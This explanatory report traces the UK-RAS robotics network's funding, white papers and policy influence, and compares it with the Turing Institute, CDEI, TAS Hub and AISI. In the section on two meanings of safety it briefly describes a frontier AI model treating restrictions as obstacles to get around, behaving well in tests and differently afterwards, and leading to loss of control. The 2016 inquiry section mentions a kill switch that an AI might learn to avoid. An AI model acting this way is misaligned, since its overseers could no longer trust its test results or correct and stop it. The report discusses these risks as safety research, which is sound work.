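# The UK-RAS Network's influence and its place among UK AI safety and ethics bodies

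## What the UK-RAS Network is and what it means by safety

The UK Robotics and Autonomous Systems Network (UK-RAS Network) is a group of British universities that coordinates academic research on robotics. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public body that funds university research, has funded it since 2015. Robotics and autonomous systems are machines that sense their surroundings, make or revise plans and act in the physical world with limited human direction. Examples include surgical robots, driverless tractors and inspection drones. The network organises events, publishes white papers and connects academics with industry and government. It does not regulate robots or test products.

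### Origins, money and members

The network grew out of industrial policy. In 2012 the government named RAS one of its "Eight Great Technologies", fields in which it expected Britain to compete internationally, and allocated £25 million to establish eight robotics centres around the country. According to Robohub's *EPSRC UK-RAS Network*, an undated profile on a robotics news site, the network dates from March 2015. Its job was to coordinate the eight robotics centres, four Centres for Doctoral Training (EPSRC programmes that train PhD students) and a growing set of partner universities.

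The network launched publicly on 24 June 2015 at the Science Museum in London, and the speeches were about growth. In the announcement from Imperial College London, the science minister Jo Johnson looked forward to "high-value, skilled jobs". The network's first chair, Guang-Zhong Yang, who directed Imperial's Hamlyn Centre for Robotic Surgery, wanted Britain to keep its competitive edge. The stated purpose was to speed up the development and adoption of robots, and the announcement does not mention safety.

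EPSRC's total spending on the network is hard to establish. Lynn (2019), in *Funding boost for EPSRC UK-RAS network*, reported a further three-year grant to pay for activities through to 2022, but didn't give a sum. The next grant, UK-RAS+, began in October 2023, and its value is also unpublished. An extension may have covered the months between the two grants.

The network gave the University of Hertfordshire £15,800 for a "topic group" on human-robot interaction, running from July 2025 to June 2026. Its steering group was to meet online, find mentors for new researchers, run a seminar series and talk to standards bodies on the network's behalf. By comparison, four research hubs for robots in nuclear, space and offshore work received £45.5 million from a separate public fund, according to the *Area of investment and support* page on robotics published by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI),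 the umbrella body to which EPSRC belongs. The network looks inexpensive beside the research it coordinates, but outsiders can't measure the difference without the grant values.

Membership is easier to trace. The launch press release, carried in RoboticsTomorrow's *Major Boost To UK Robotics Capability With Launch of EPSRC UK Robotics* (2015), listed twelve founding members. The Robohub profile lists 35 partner universities. A biography of a later chair, *Prof Robert Richardson (co-I)*, gives 30 universities and over 2,500 members, presumably counting individual researchers. Most of these figures are undated, so they support little more than a rise from twelve institutions to thirty or more.

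Yang had moved to chairing the network's advisory board by April 2019. Robert Richardson, a professor of robotics at Leeds, was running the network by 2022 but has since stepped down. University of Leeds' *Groundbreaking robotics platform for Research Technicians wins £2 million UKRI fund* describes him as the former executive chair. The £2 million is for UKRAS STEPS, a scheme for laboratory technicians that Richardson leads and that is separate from the network despite its similar name. The University of Manchester now describes itself as the network's lead partner.

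Much of the network's public work is outreach. It coordinated UK Robotics Week. Oxford Robotics Institute's *UK Robotics and Autonomous Systems Network* describes a contest at the second one, in June 2017, in which schoolchildren designed a virtual robot bug and taught it to move. By 2019 the week had over 180 events. It later became the UK Festival of Robotics, and the network added annual awards for researchers. At a showcase at Nottingham Trent University in September 2025, exhibitors demonstrated robotics kits, according to Lancaster University's *UK-RAS Network Showcase*.

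UKRI credits the network with academic leadership and coordination and with encouraging public engagement. UKRI funds the network, so its praise deserves some discount, but the description fits the network's activities. The network can advise the bodies responsible for inspection and enforcement, but it has no power to stop a robot from going on sale. Those bodies include the Health and Safety Executive, which enforces the law on workplace machinery, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which oversees surgical robots as medical devices.

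### The white papers

The white papers are the main written record of the network's views. In the foreword to the UK-RAS Network's *Agricultural Robotics* (2018), Yang called the series one of the network's core activities and said it was meant to survey a field's progress and obstacles and give researchers and policymakers a basis for discussing what should come next. He planned to update the papers every year and invited readers to point out omissions.

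Academics write the network's papers. The farming paper has four lead authors, two from the University of Lincoln and one each from Harper Adams University and Manchester, with 25 further contributors. All but one of the 25 worked at universities or colleges, and the other worked at Akva Group Scotland, a supplier to fish farms. Other papers draw on other disciplines. *Urban robotics and automation*, which the network commissioned from Marvin, While and colleagues, sets out an agenda for robots in cities and stresses supportive regulation and room for experiments in urban space. John McDermid, the philosopher Zoe Porter and three researchers at other institutions wrote the ethics paper, according to the University of York's *UK-RAS Network white paper on ethical issues for RAS*.

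The network's papers cover a wide range of subjects. Housing LIN's *Robotics in Social Care* presents the network's proposal to use connected technology to link care at home, in residential homes and in hospital. RoboticsTomorrow's *UK Robotics* (2021) describes two papers from July 2021, on workforce skills and on surgical robots, as a roadmap of "skills, education and regulatory" measures for "accelerated uptake". A paper published a year later reviewed British work on legged robots that inspect gas facilities and monitor radiation. RoboticsTomorrow's *EPSRC UK-RAS Network Launches Key Whitepaper* (2022) announced it as a guide for policymakers and other stakeholders. UK-RAS Network's *Interoperable Robotics Proving Grounds* (2023) makes a case for investing in shared sites where developers can test their machines.

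The farming paper shows what this kind of document asks for. Tom Duckett and his co-authors named five barriers to robots on British farms:

- The research community was small and scattered.
- It had no doctoral training centre of its own.
- Government had paid for work close to market and neglected basic research.
- Projects were too few and too small, and the field needed some large "moon shot" efforts.
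- Roboticists, farmers and plant breeders needed better ways to work together. A breeder might, for instance, develop fruit that a robot can see and pick easily.

These requests for money, people and coordination are roughly what one would expect from a body that exists to coordinate researchers. Safety appears only in the fourth barrier, which lists "safe operation" with navigation and grasping among the technologies that a working farm robot has to combine.

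### UK-RAS+ and the period after it

The UK-RAS+ grant runs from 1 October 2023 to 30 September 2026, and the University of Manchester's record of it lists three aims. The first is to start and strengthen fundamental research at low "technology readiness levels", a scale that goes from a basic principle to a system proven in use. Duckett and his co-authors had complained five years earlier that research at the low end of the scale was neglected. The second aim is to build links with overseas groups, partly to influence policy abroad, and the third is to support early-career researchers. Neither safety nor assurance is a separate aim.

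It is unclear whether EPSRC has funded a successor to UK-RAS+. Manchester's record lists the project as active, but such records are often out of date. UKRI's *Area of investment and support* page on AI and robotics, updated on 12 November 2026, lists EPSRC's doctoral centres, fellowships and research hubs, but not the network or a successor. This is weak evidence of closure, because most programmes on the page are worth tens of millions of pounds and a small coordinating grant could easily be left out.

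New public money for robotics has gone elsewhere. On 9 October 2026, nine days after the planned end of UK-RAS+, the government announced £40 million for Robotics Adoption Hubs in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Brits to benefit from faster recovery from surgeries and better harvests* (2026). The hubs offer businesses and public services advice and demonstrations, so that a farmer can see a picking machine at work before buying one. Some people are involved in both the hubs and the network. Simon Pearson, a lead author of the 2018 farming paper, is executive director of the Lincoln hub. But the hubs serve firms and public services that might use robots, while the network's members are the academics who study and build them.

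Innovate UK Business Connect's *Robotics Adoption Central Convening Body summer 2026* (2026) describes a competition to choose an organisation that will bring the adoption hubs together nationally and act as their secretariat. The role resembles the network's old one, so a reader might also take the winner for the network's successor, but the winner will not convene university robotics. It must also find a way to support itself by the end of the project. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, reran the competition after the first attempt failed. It offers between £500,000 and £2 million over up to 42 months. At the maximum, a full-length project would cost about £570,000 a year, one of the few public prices for this sort of work.

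### Two meanings of safety

The farming paper treats safety as protecting people near machines from physical harm through better engineering. Duckett and his co-authors point out that the mechanical linkages on large farm vehicles are among the most common causes of injury and death on farms, and that electric drives could remove the danger. They expect people and robots to share fields and packing sheds for years to come, and insist that this collaboration "must be safe".

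Safety also matters to roboticists because customers won't buy robots without it. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Robotics adoption in the UK* describes a 2026 showcase where participants said that the technology was largely ready. They lacked, among other things, the "assurance evidence" and "regulatory clarity" needed to turn trials into routine use.

Assurance here means producing evidence that justifies confidence in a system's safety or other properties. It includes verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that the specification is what users need. A robot arm that always stops within 20 centimetres, as specified, passes verification, but it fails validation if people stand 10 centimetres away, because it is still dangerous to them. The University of Liverpool lists Robert Merrifield of Imperial as the network's representative on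 the advisory group of a multi-university verification project, alongside members from EPSRC and the nuclear company Sellafield.

Engineers can bring the evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The argument depends heavily on that use and setting.

Suppose a company wants to run a small driverless van that delivers parcels. Its engineers first list hazards, such as a child stepping out between parked cars, low sun blinding a camera, or the radio link dropping. For each hazard, they estimate how likely it is and how bad the result would be. Then they limit the van to mapped streets and 15 miles per hour, and bar it from driving in snow. Each restriction removes some hazards from the list or makes them less severe.

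Next they plan the handover to a human. If the van meets something it can't deal with, such as a flooded road, it calls a remote operator. If the operator needs five seconds to understand the scene, a van travelling at 15 miles per hour covers about 33 metres in that time. That is too slow to help the child between the parked cars, so the van must brake by itself, and handover is kept for problems that can wait while the van stands still. The engineers then test the brakes and sensors, record the results, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, perhaps by comparing it with the risk from a human-driven van. If the company later wants to deliver at night, they have to revisit the argument.

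The same procedure is hard to apply to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because the developer can't list the uses in advance. A single model may draft a contract and repair a hospital's software on the same day, for customers the developer never meets. Rules of use and trained refusals narrow the range of uses somewhat, but there is no equivalent of a map of permitted streets. Handover is also harder, because a model that works through hundreds of steps on a computer may have done the damage before anyone looks.

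The van's engineers and researchers who work on frontier AI differ more deeply over what counts as a fault. The engineers worry mainly about parts that break, sensors that misread and situations nobody foresaw. The researchers worry about those too, but also about a model that very effectively pursues a goal its makers did not intend. Such a model might treat a restriction as an obstacle to get around. It might also behave well in tests and differently afterwards, which would undermine the evidence on which an ordinary safety case rests. The extreme case is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. A parcel van's hazard list does not include this risk and has little need to.

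The divide is partly one of degree, since robots also learn and a farm field is much less predictable than a factory. But official definitions of robotics exclude frontier models that are only software. Innovate UK Business Connect's *The UK RAS Landscape* (2025) defines "advanced robotics" as machines that can move themselves or their manipulators, and the 2026 competition for a convening body excludes systems made only of software. A language model that runs in a data centre falls outside both definitions, however capable it is. The same model installed in the delivery van would fall within them. Engineers could still cap the van's speed and choose its streets, but they would find it much harder to list what the van might do.

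## What the record of funding and policy shows about its influence

### The investment claim

The network's boldest claim about itself is that its public engagement and support for government "have led to significant investment" by research funders, industry and universities. Its organisers make this claim in the UK-RAS+ grant description on the University of Manchester's website, and give two programmes as examples. Robots for a Safer World funded machines that do dangerous work, for instance in nuclear plants. Trustworthy Autonomous Systems funded research into when people can rely on machines that act with little supervision. Researchers write grant descriptions to win grants, so this one probably describes the network's record generously.

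The phrase "led to" can refer to activity, contribution or cause. The network was certainly active, running events, publishing papers and advising officials. It contributed to a programme if that advice changed something, such as which topics the funders chose or which universities bid together. It caused the programme only if the funders would not otherwise have paid for it. There is good public evidence of activity and of at least one contribution, to a parliamentary inquiry in 2016, but only weak evidence of cause.

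Robots for a Safer World was part of the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund, which the prime minister, Theresa May, announced to business leaders on 21 November 2016. The government named robotics and AI among the technologies it wanted the fund to back, according to Out-Law News' *New UK centre on robotics being considered* (2017). The network had launched publicly 17 months before the announcement, so it had time to make its case. But ministers had picked robotics as one of the Eight Great Technologies in 2012, before the network existed, and would quite likely have put robots in the fund anyway. The network may still have influenced which robots the fund backed. It is unclear who first proposed either programme, though the officials who drafted and approved the business cases could settle it.

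Evaluations of the spending measure its results, so even a favourable one would not show who persuaded ministers to fund the robotics challenge. Puri, Urwick and colleagues (2026), in *Impact Evaluation of the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund*, assessed the whole £2.6 billion fund and its 20 challenges, and concluded that the fund had "decisively enhanced" Britain's capacity to innovate. They examined what happened after the government awarded the money, including new research, private investment and collaboration.

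Official totals for robotics spending don't support the claim either. In February 2020 the government told MPs that it had committed £447 million to robotics projects since the RAS 2020 strategy was published in 2014, with universities and industry pledging another £227 million. Its reply, printed in the House of Commons Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee's *Automation and the future of work* (2020), describes the network separately, as a source of academic leadership, events and links with industry. It also says the network began "with a £25 million capital investment", but that money was for the robotics centres, not the network's own budget.

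The Robotics Growth Partnership's *Smart Machines Strategy 2035* (2025) gives a later total of at least £600 million in public and private investment since 2014. The partnership is a committee of experts appointed by the government. Its strategy lists the network among the routes by which money had reached the field, alongside the challenge fund, the Ministry of Defence and the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority. This suggests that the partnership did not consider the network responsible for the challenge fund's interest in robots. Richardson, the network's second chair, was one of the strategy's ten authors.

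Robotics funding was also rising before the network arrived. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) records the research councils telling MPs that EPSRC's robotics funding had tripled since 2010, to £33.8 million. The network had existed for only about a year of that period. Most of the money for British robotics research came from the European Union, whose share the prime minister's science advisers put at 80% in 2015.

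Two influential documents also predate the network, so it cannot take credit for them. EPSRC's Principles of Robotics, a set of ethical rules for people who design and use robots, came out of a workshop in 2010. RAS 2020 appeared in July 2014. David Lane of Heriot-Watt University and Rob Buckingham, who later directed a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, wrote it through a group of academics and industrialists supported by Innovate UK. Both documents are easy to mistake for the network's work because the same funders and many of the same people were involved throughout.

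### The 2016 Commons inquiry

The network's advisory role is clearest in a House of Commons inquiry into robotics and AI, which the Science and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, opened in March 2016. The committee had asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy, and the government could not produce one. The MPs received 67 written submissions, heard 12 witnesses over two days and visited the AI company Google DeepMind in London. The network sent a submission but did not appear as a witness. The witnesses included Buckingham and Philip Nelson, who chaired Research Councils UK, the umbrella body for EPSRC and the other research councils.

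The network warned that verifying and validating autonomous systems was "extremely challenging", because designers increasingly build them to learn and adapt while in use. For example, if a warehouse robot keeps adjusting how it grips boxes after it has been tested, the test results no longer fully describe how it behaves. The MPs cited this warning and put verification and validation first in their list of ethical issues needing serious attention. The network can't take sole credit for that, because Innovate UK and Lane made almost the same point in their own submissions, and the MPs quoted all three in a single paragraph.

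In *Written evidence submitted to the UK Parliamentary Select Committee*, Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory explains that he drafted the paper on ethics at the request of EPSRC and the network, which included a shortened version in its own submission. The committee also received evidence under his own name, presumably the full paper, and quoted it more than once. Winfield argued that investigators must be able to inspect the logic behind a machine's disastrous decision. He also suggested that people trust airlines partly because the industry is highly regulated and has robust ways of investigating accidents. If the evidence the committee quoted was the paper the network requested, it is the network's best-documented contribution to policy, though a count of mentions of the network's name would miss it.

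The inquiry also received a joint submission from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and two like-minded groups. The Oxford and Cambridge centres both studied threats to humanity's survival. At the first session, Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Oxford institute told MPs that nobody really knew how AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, had outplayed the best human player. He wanted AI systems to make decisions in ways that people could follow (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2016).

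At this point MPs seem to have treated the roboticists' testing problem and the AI researchers' control problem as one subject. They cited Cotton-Barratt and the network in the same footnote to support the view that AI needed a governance framework. Their discussion of verification moved within three paragraphs from the network's comments on learning machines to a "kill switch". DeepMind and Oxford academics were designing the switch so that people could interrupt an AI system without the system learning to avoid interruption. The MPs then turned to a paper on AI safety by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two American universities.

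The MPs separated robotics from AI again when they made their recommendations. They ended their chapter on ethics and law by calling for a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The commission would set out principles for developing and using AI, and advise ministers on regulation. The innovation charity Nesta had proposed something similar, and so had the existential-risk groups, who modelled their proposal on Mary Warnock's 1980s inquiry into the ethics of IVF.

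The MPs' chapter on research and funding ended with a call for a RAS Leadership Council, drawn from universities, industry and government. The council would help produce a national robotics strategy that would include a national institute. So the network's evidence on verification helped make the case for the AI commission, while its everyday coordination work belonged with the leadership council. The MPs proposed no formal role for the network in either body.

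### What the government did with the recommendations

The Turing Institute's chief executive, Alan Wilson, wrote to the committee offering to lead the creation of the commission, Tech Monitor reported. The government's reply to the MPs came out on 16 January 2017, according to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* page. A day later the Royal Society (2017) published a statement by two academics leading its work on data governance, who welcomed a "signal" that ministers would draw on expertise when settling principles and regulation. The commission never opened, and by June 2018 the UK government was relying on an Office for Artificial Intelligence, an AI Council and a future Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

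Lane and Buckingham first recommended the leadership council in RAS 2020, to oversee the strategy and bring in senior people from business and government. The science minister, Greg Clark (2015), agreed to set it up in an open letter, *Response to the Robotics and Autonomous Systems Strategy*. The UK government's *Government wants UK to lead global robotics technology* (2015) announced the promise on 23 March 2015, a few weeks before a general election.

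The leadership council was never set up. Buckingham told the MPs in 2016 that "there was a change of Government and a slight change of direction". The new government said that "things have moved on", and pointed to a meeting of senior officials and to a civil servant responsible for robotics in the business department. Nelson said that the research councils were still trying to coordinate the field without a council. His organisation complained of "isolated pockets of excellence" and asked for more coordination between universities and industry. The network, which exists to coordinate, was then about a year old, so the complaint isn't a fair verdict on it, but it does suggest that the network's funders did not think an academic network could do a leadership council's job.

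Out-Law News reported that the government, when asked again, promised in January 2017 only to "consider the best model of leadership" for robotics and to review whether the field needed a new centre.

### Robotics policy since 2019

In July 2019, five years after RAS 2020, the government announced the Robotics Growth Partnership, the nearest thing to a leadership council. Lane became co-chair with Paul Clarke of the online grocer Ocado, and Buckingham was a member by 2025. The partnership can therefore be traced much more clearly to RAS 2020 than to the network.

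The partnership also started without a national strategy to oversee. A second Commons committee, the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee, had asked for a UK robot and AI strategy by the end of 2020. The government declined in its reply, arguing that technologies and their uses varied too much between industries for a single plan on workplace automation. It preferred separate schemes for manufacturing and self-driving vehicles, and gave the partnership the job of developing an action plan for robotics.

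The partnership's members worked on the Smart Machines Strategy through 2023 and 2024, and the government published it in February 2025 as an independent report. They received 54 written responses to a draft, and academics and researchers were the largest group among those who used the online form. The Smart Machines Strategy names the network twice, in the list of investment routes and as an example of Britain's open approach to international research. It lists Richardson under his Leeds laboratory and doesn't mention the network there.

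None of the strategy's ten recommendations gives the network anything to do. The Robotics Growth Partnership wanted an Office for Smart Machines inside government, regional hubs where firms could try robots before buying, a ten-year research programme, and a new centre of excellence to build shared tools and connect people across the field. Connecting people is roughly what the network does, yet the Partnership wanted the centre kept outside the university system to protect its "autonomy and neutrality". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network had become central to robotics policy, especially since a former or serving chair helped write the strategy.

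The strategy recommends continued support for a "National UK RAS Regulations, Standards and Ethics Committee", which it does not describe as part of the network despite the similar name. The committee was to work with regulators, the AI Safety Institute and the TAS Hub on trusted quality marks for robots. That task is much closer to safety than anything the members attributed to the network.

Ministers did not commit to the strategy. On the day of publication, the science minister, Patrick Vallance (2025), praised the partnership's work in *Response to the Smart Machines Strategy 2035* and promised to "carefully consider" its recommendations. He accepted none of them in the letter and did not mention the network. Robotics had already become a lower priority for the government. It was one of eight favoured technologies in 2012, but the government left it off a list of five critical technologies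 in 2023, as the partnership's members noted with some regret.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has since set up another advisory group, whose *Robotics Advisory Group* page lists 18 people, including co-chairs from the department and the government's research agency ARIA. Two members, Samia Nefti-Meziani of Birmingham and Dave Swan of the robot maker Tharsus, also served on the Robotics Growth Partnership. Simon Pearson, a lead author of the network's farming paper, is also a member. Neither Yang nor Richardson is a member, nor is anyone from Manchester, the network's lead partner. The trade bodies techUK and Automate UK have seats, but the network has none under its own name. Its ideas could still reach the group through Pearson or other academics, but it would then be hard to tell the network's influence from theirs.

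People in the field still complain that nobody is in charge. In *Our response to Robotics & Automation policy consultation*, the National Robotarium, a robotics centre in Edinburgh, welcomes public money for adoption hubs but argues that Britain lacks "a comprehensive national robotics strategy". The Robotarium would probably benefit from such a strategy, but the history mostly supports its argument. RAS 2020 was never official policy, the government refused a single automation strategy in 2020, and the 2025 strategy was independent advice.

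The government has focused mainly on getting more robots into use. In March 2026 a peer asked about plans to regulate AI in robots and machinery. The minister's answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opened with growth, productivity and £52 million for the adoption hubs. (The National Robotarium puts the figure at £40 million.) This emphasis fits the network's founding purpose of speeding up adoption, but the government already wanted robotics to bring growth before the network began, so the match is poor evidence that the network caused the emphasis.

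### What can be counted

The network has published at least eight white papers, and its robotics week had more than 180 events in 2019. These figures indicate steady work, but they don't measure how many people came or what they did afterwards, and the events could have varied widely in size. Another publicly backed body, the Knowledge Transfer Network, drew over 500 delegates to a single robotics and AI showcase in Manchester in March 2019. Attendance is a firmer measure than the number of events, but it is also weak evidence of influence on policy.

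Citations are somewhat better evidence, because they at least show that someone used the work. In 2016 the MPs cited the network's submission when discussing skills, verification, governance, regulation and research funding. Some of these citations carry little weight. For instance, when discussing whether AI might need a body like the Civil Aviation Authority, the MPs cited the network only as a "see also" after Nelson's evidence.

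Academic citations have a different weakness, because citation totals don't separate endorsements from other citations. A researcher might cite the farming paper for its survey of fruit-picking robots and have no opinion on its requests for funding.

Similar names also make the network's influence harder to trace. *Why doesn't the UK make more Robots*, a white paper on Britain's weakness in manufacturing robots, acknowledges support from "UK RAS STEPS", Richardson's separate scheme for technicians. Someone searching carelessly would count the paper as a success for the network.

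Judging the network by national results would be no fairer, because a small academic network has little influence over what factories buy. Britain had 101 industrial robots per 10,000 workers in 2020, according to the partnership's members, against 175 in Slovakia and 932 in South Korea. That looks like failure if the aim was to speed up adoption. Anyone who credits the network with hundreds of millions of pounds in investment because the money came after 2015 should, by the same reasoning, blame it for Britain's low number of robots.

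It is unclear whether EPSRC has commissioned an independent evaluation of the network. A useful evaluation would include interviews with the officials responsible for the two programmes, to find out whose advice they took, and a comparison of early drafts with the final versions. Puri and colleagues assessed the challenge fund by interviewing people involved, mapping collaborations and analysing policy citations. The same methods would work here on a much smaller scale, provided that the evaluators interview the officials while they still remember what happened.

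## How it compares with four other UK bodies

Four other publicly funded bodies have worked on AI safety or ethics in Britain during the network's lifetime. The Alan Turing Institute is the national institute for data science and AI. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation advised the government on the responsible use of data and algorithms. The TAS Hub coordinated university research into autonomous systems that people can trust. The AI Safety Institute (AISI), which became the AI Security Institute in 2025, tests frontier models for the government.

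The bodies' budgets cover different periods and things, so the table below gives only a rough sense of scale. The Turing figure, from the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025), is one year's spending. The TAS figure covers several years of a whole research programme, of which the hub was only one part. It comes from *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF)* (2026), an evaluation that UKRI commissioned from the consultancy Technopolis. AISI's £120 million, announced in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), is on top of its existing budget.

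Staff figures are less complete. The technology minister Ian Murray told Parliament in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025) that the Centre's successor unit had about 32.9 full-time equivalent staff at the end of the 2023–24 financial year. The closest equivalent in the Turing's accounts is its wage bill.

| | UK-RAS Network | Alan Turing Institute | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | TAS Hub | AISI |
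|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start and founder | 2015, EPSRC | 2015, EPSRC and five universities | 2018, UK government | 2020, UKRI | 2023, UK government |
| Legal form | University network on a research grant | Charity and company limited by guarantee | Part of a government department | University team on a research grant | Part of a government department |
| Money | Value of main grants unpublished | £58.1m spent in 2024–25 | Departmental budget | £33.9m for the whole TAS programme | £120m extra, announced October 2026 |
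| Staff | Academics at 30 or more member universities | £31.5m in staff costs, 2024–25 | About 33, March 2024 | Academics at three universities | In-house technical researchers |
| Harms it addresses | Injury by robots, unreliable machines | Cyber attacks, extreme weather, heart disease; also unfair public-sector AI | Bias, secretive algorithms, misuse of data | Machines that people trust too much or too little | Weapons, cyber attacks and crime using AI; loss of control |
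| Access to AI systems | Members' own robots | Its own models, partners' data | By invitation | Researchers' and partners' systems | Frontier models, by agreement with companies |
| Formal powers | None | None | None | None | None to block a release |
| Main outputs | White papers, events | Research, software, guidance | Guidance, standards, surveys | Research, policy reviews | Model tests, testing software |
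| Status in late 2026 | Grant due to end in September; successor unclear | Open, under reform | Absorbed into other teams in 2025 | Some work continues at Responsible AI UK | Open and growing |

### Where the comparison is unfair

The network looks weak in this table, partly because the table favours bodies with their own researchers. The Turing spent more in one year than the TAS programme received in total, and 54% of that spending went on staff. The institute can list its researchers' papers as outputs, but credit for a paper by a roboticist at Leeds goes to the university and the grant that funded the work, even if the co-authors met at a network event. The Knowledge Transfer Network and the London Robotics Network are fairer comparisons than a national institute. *Science landscape seminar*, a government paper, lists them with the UK-RAS Network among groups that "help facilitate and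 co-ordinate" robotics research.

The Centre and AISI had a different advantage because they worked inside government. Ministers could turn their advice into policy by publishing it, whereas the network first has to persuade an official to read its paper.

Of the four bodies, the TAS Hub is most like the network, since its main job was also to coordinate academics. But UKRI funded the hub's research groups on the understanding that they would work closely with the hub, whereas a university can ignore the network with little consequence.

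### The Alan Turing Institute

The institute's best-known work on ethics is a 2019 guide for civil servants, *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, by its researcher David Leslie. Under the guide, a team should work out who a system might harm before building it, and record its decisions so that somebody can answer for them later. For example, a council that wanted software to rank families for social work visits would have to ask which families its records overrepresent. For Leslie, a safe system is accurate, reliable, secure and robust, which is close to the roboticists' idea of safety.

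The Turing worked on the guide with the Office for AI and the Government Digital Service, and the government built it into its own advice on using AI in the public sector. The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024) still listed it among the institute's contributions to policy. None of the network's white papers had such a direct route into government. It is much less clear how many departments changed a project because of the guide.

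Ethics now has a smaller place at the institute. An independent panel reviewed the institute in 2023 for EPSRC's *Alan Turing Institute QQR Final Report* (2024), and the institute concluded that it had taken on too many projects. It says it then examined over 100 of them and closed, spun out or completed 78. Jean Innes, the chief executive at the time, said the cuts were no reflection on the quality of the work.

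In 2025 staff alleged that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had threatened to withdraw the Turing Institute's funding unless it did more defence research, Times Higher Education reported in *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure* (2025). The institute agreed in August to "step up" that work. Innes announced her departure in September, and employees called for a complete change of leadership, according to Times Higher Education's *UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025). In October the institute appointed Blythe Crawford, a former RAF air commodore, to review how it could support the government's defence aims, according to Claridge's *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme* (2025). The institute's chair, Douglas Gurr, defended the changes as bold decisions at a time of national need.

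The accounts suggest that the shift began before Kyle's intervention. The institute's income from government contracts rose from £2.86 million in 2020–21 to £12.94 million in 2024–25, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE*. In 2024–25, a subsidiary that receives the institute's defence and security income brought in £14.4 million, about 29% of the institute's total income. The institute also held £0.6 million in a reserve for its safe and ethical AI programme. That is far less than the subsidiary's income, although the two sums aren't strictly comparable because a reserve isn't an annual budget.

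UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* describes a midterm review that found clear scientific excellence but judged the institute's value for money "not yet satisfactory". The reviewers wanted the institute to have a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence, and to bring back external scientific advice. By 30 November 2026 it was making "positive progress", according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026). In 2016 MPs had proposed that the institute host a national commission on AI, but it would now be an odd choice.

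### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

The Centre's AI assurance roadmap, published in December 2021, argued that Britain needed an industry of independent checkers for AI, roughly as it has accountants to audit company books. The idea was familiar to safety engineers, and the roadmap applied it to AI in general. A bank that buys software to screen loan applications, for example, usually can't inspect it properly. An outside firm could test the software for errors and bias and give the bank evidence to rely on. For this to work, the checkers need common standards and customers need a reason to pay them.

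The roadmap's main effect was to make assurance a continuing government job. When the Centre's successor closed, its work on the "AI assurance ecosystem" moved to the department's AI Opportunities Unit, according to a second parliamentary answer, Murray (2025), in *Innovation*. That is a real result for a unit of about 33 people, though it is not much evidence that the checks make AI safer.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation itself fared worse. It began with a board of prominent outsiders, including the fertility expert Robert Winston and Patricia Hodgson, a former head of the media regulator Ofcom (ITPro, *UK gov appoints first seats for Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*). Its first chair, Roger Taylor, wrote in its *Two year review* (2021) that he saw no inherent contradiction between ethics and innovation. In September 2023 the government let the terms of a later board run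 out and did not replace it. The Centre had never been legally independent, so losing the board removed its main source of outside scrutiny.

Five months later the government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The new name dropped "ethics" and added "adoption", which invites the complaint that promoting AI had become more important than questioning it. The official notice, *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, said instead that the name reflected the unit's existing role in developing tools for responsible use. That explanation is partly fair, because the unit did build such tools, including a standard for public bodies to disclose the algorithms they use.

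In January 2025 the department split up the unit. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) presented this as integration into larger teams. On 20 October 2025 Murray said that the unit's public-sector work had joined the Government Digital Service. A day later he said there was "no direct equivalence" between the unit's functions and what that service now does. The two answers are hard to reconcile, and they make it hard to find out how many people still work on data ethics.

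### The TAS Hub and Responsible AI UK

The TAS Hub started in September 2020 with a team from Southampton, Nottingham and King's College London. UKRI paid separate groups, called nodes, to study particular problems, such as regulation or machines whose functions change over time. The hub connected the nodes with each other, industry and government. It also commissioned work, including the reviews in King's College London's *Trusted autonomous systems*, which cover subjects from reliability to privacy for policymakers.

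The hub treated trust as two problems. *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*, from Horizon, a research institute at Nottingham, explains that engineers can judge a machine through assurance and certification, while users and the public judge it more subjectively. The two judgements can differ. A hospital delivery robot might pass every test but sit unused because nurses don't trust it, or nurses might rely on one that gets stuck in crowded corridors. In *Trust Me?*, McGarry (2021) reported that experts from universities and industry at a hub workshop saw trust as a "distributed concern". It depends on a web of relationships, so improving the machine alone may not be enough.

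The TAS Functionality Node, a UKRI-funded team at Bristol, studied machines that adapt while in use. It concluded that such machines raise hard questions about how to specify, design, verify and regulate them. UKRI was funding this work four years after the network and others had warned MPs about much the same problem, which suggests shared concerns rather than influence.

The evidence on the TAS programme's results is thin. Rosemberg, Brown and Yordanova (2026), in *Final Evaluation of the UKRI Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF)*, found that the Department for Transport had used information from the hub in its 2025 Transport AI Action Plan. This is a documented effect on policy, but the plan aims to encourage the transport sector to adopt AI, and safety is only part of that. The evaluation covered the whole £831 million fund, which supported 34 programmes. TAS was not among the eight chosen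 for detailed case studies, which are listed in Technopolis' *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) evaluation* (2026).

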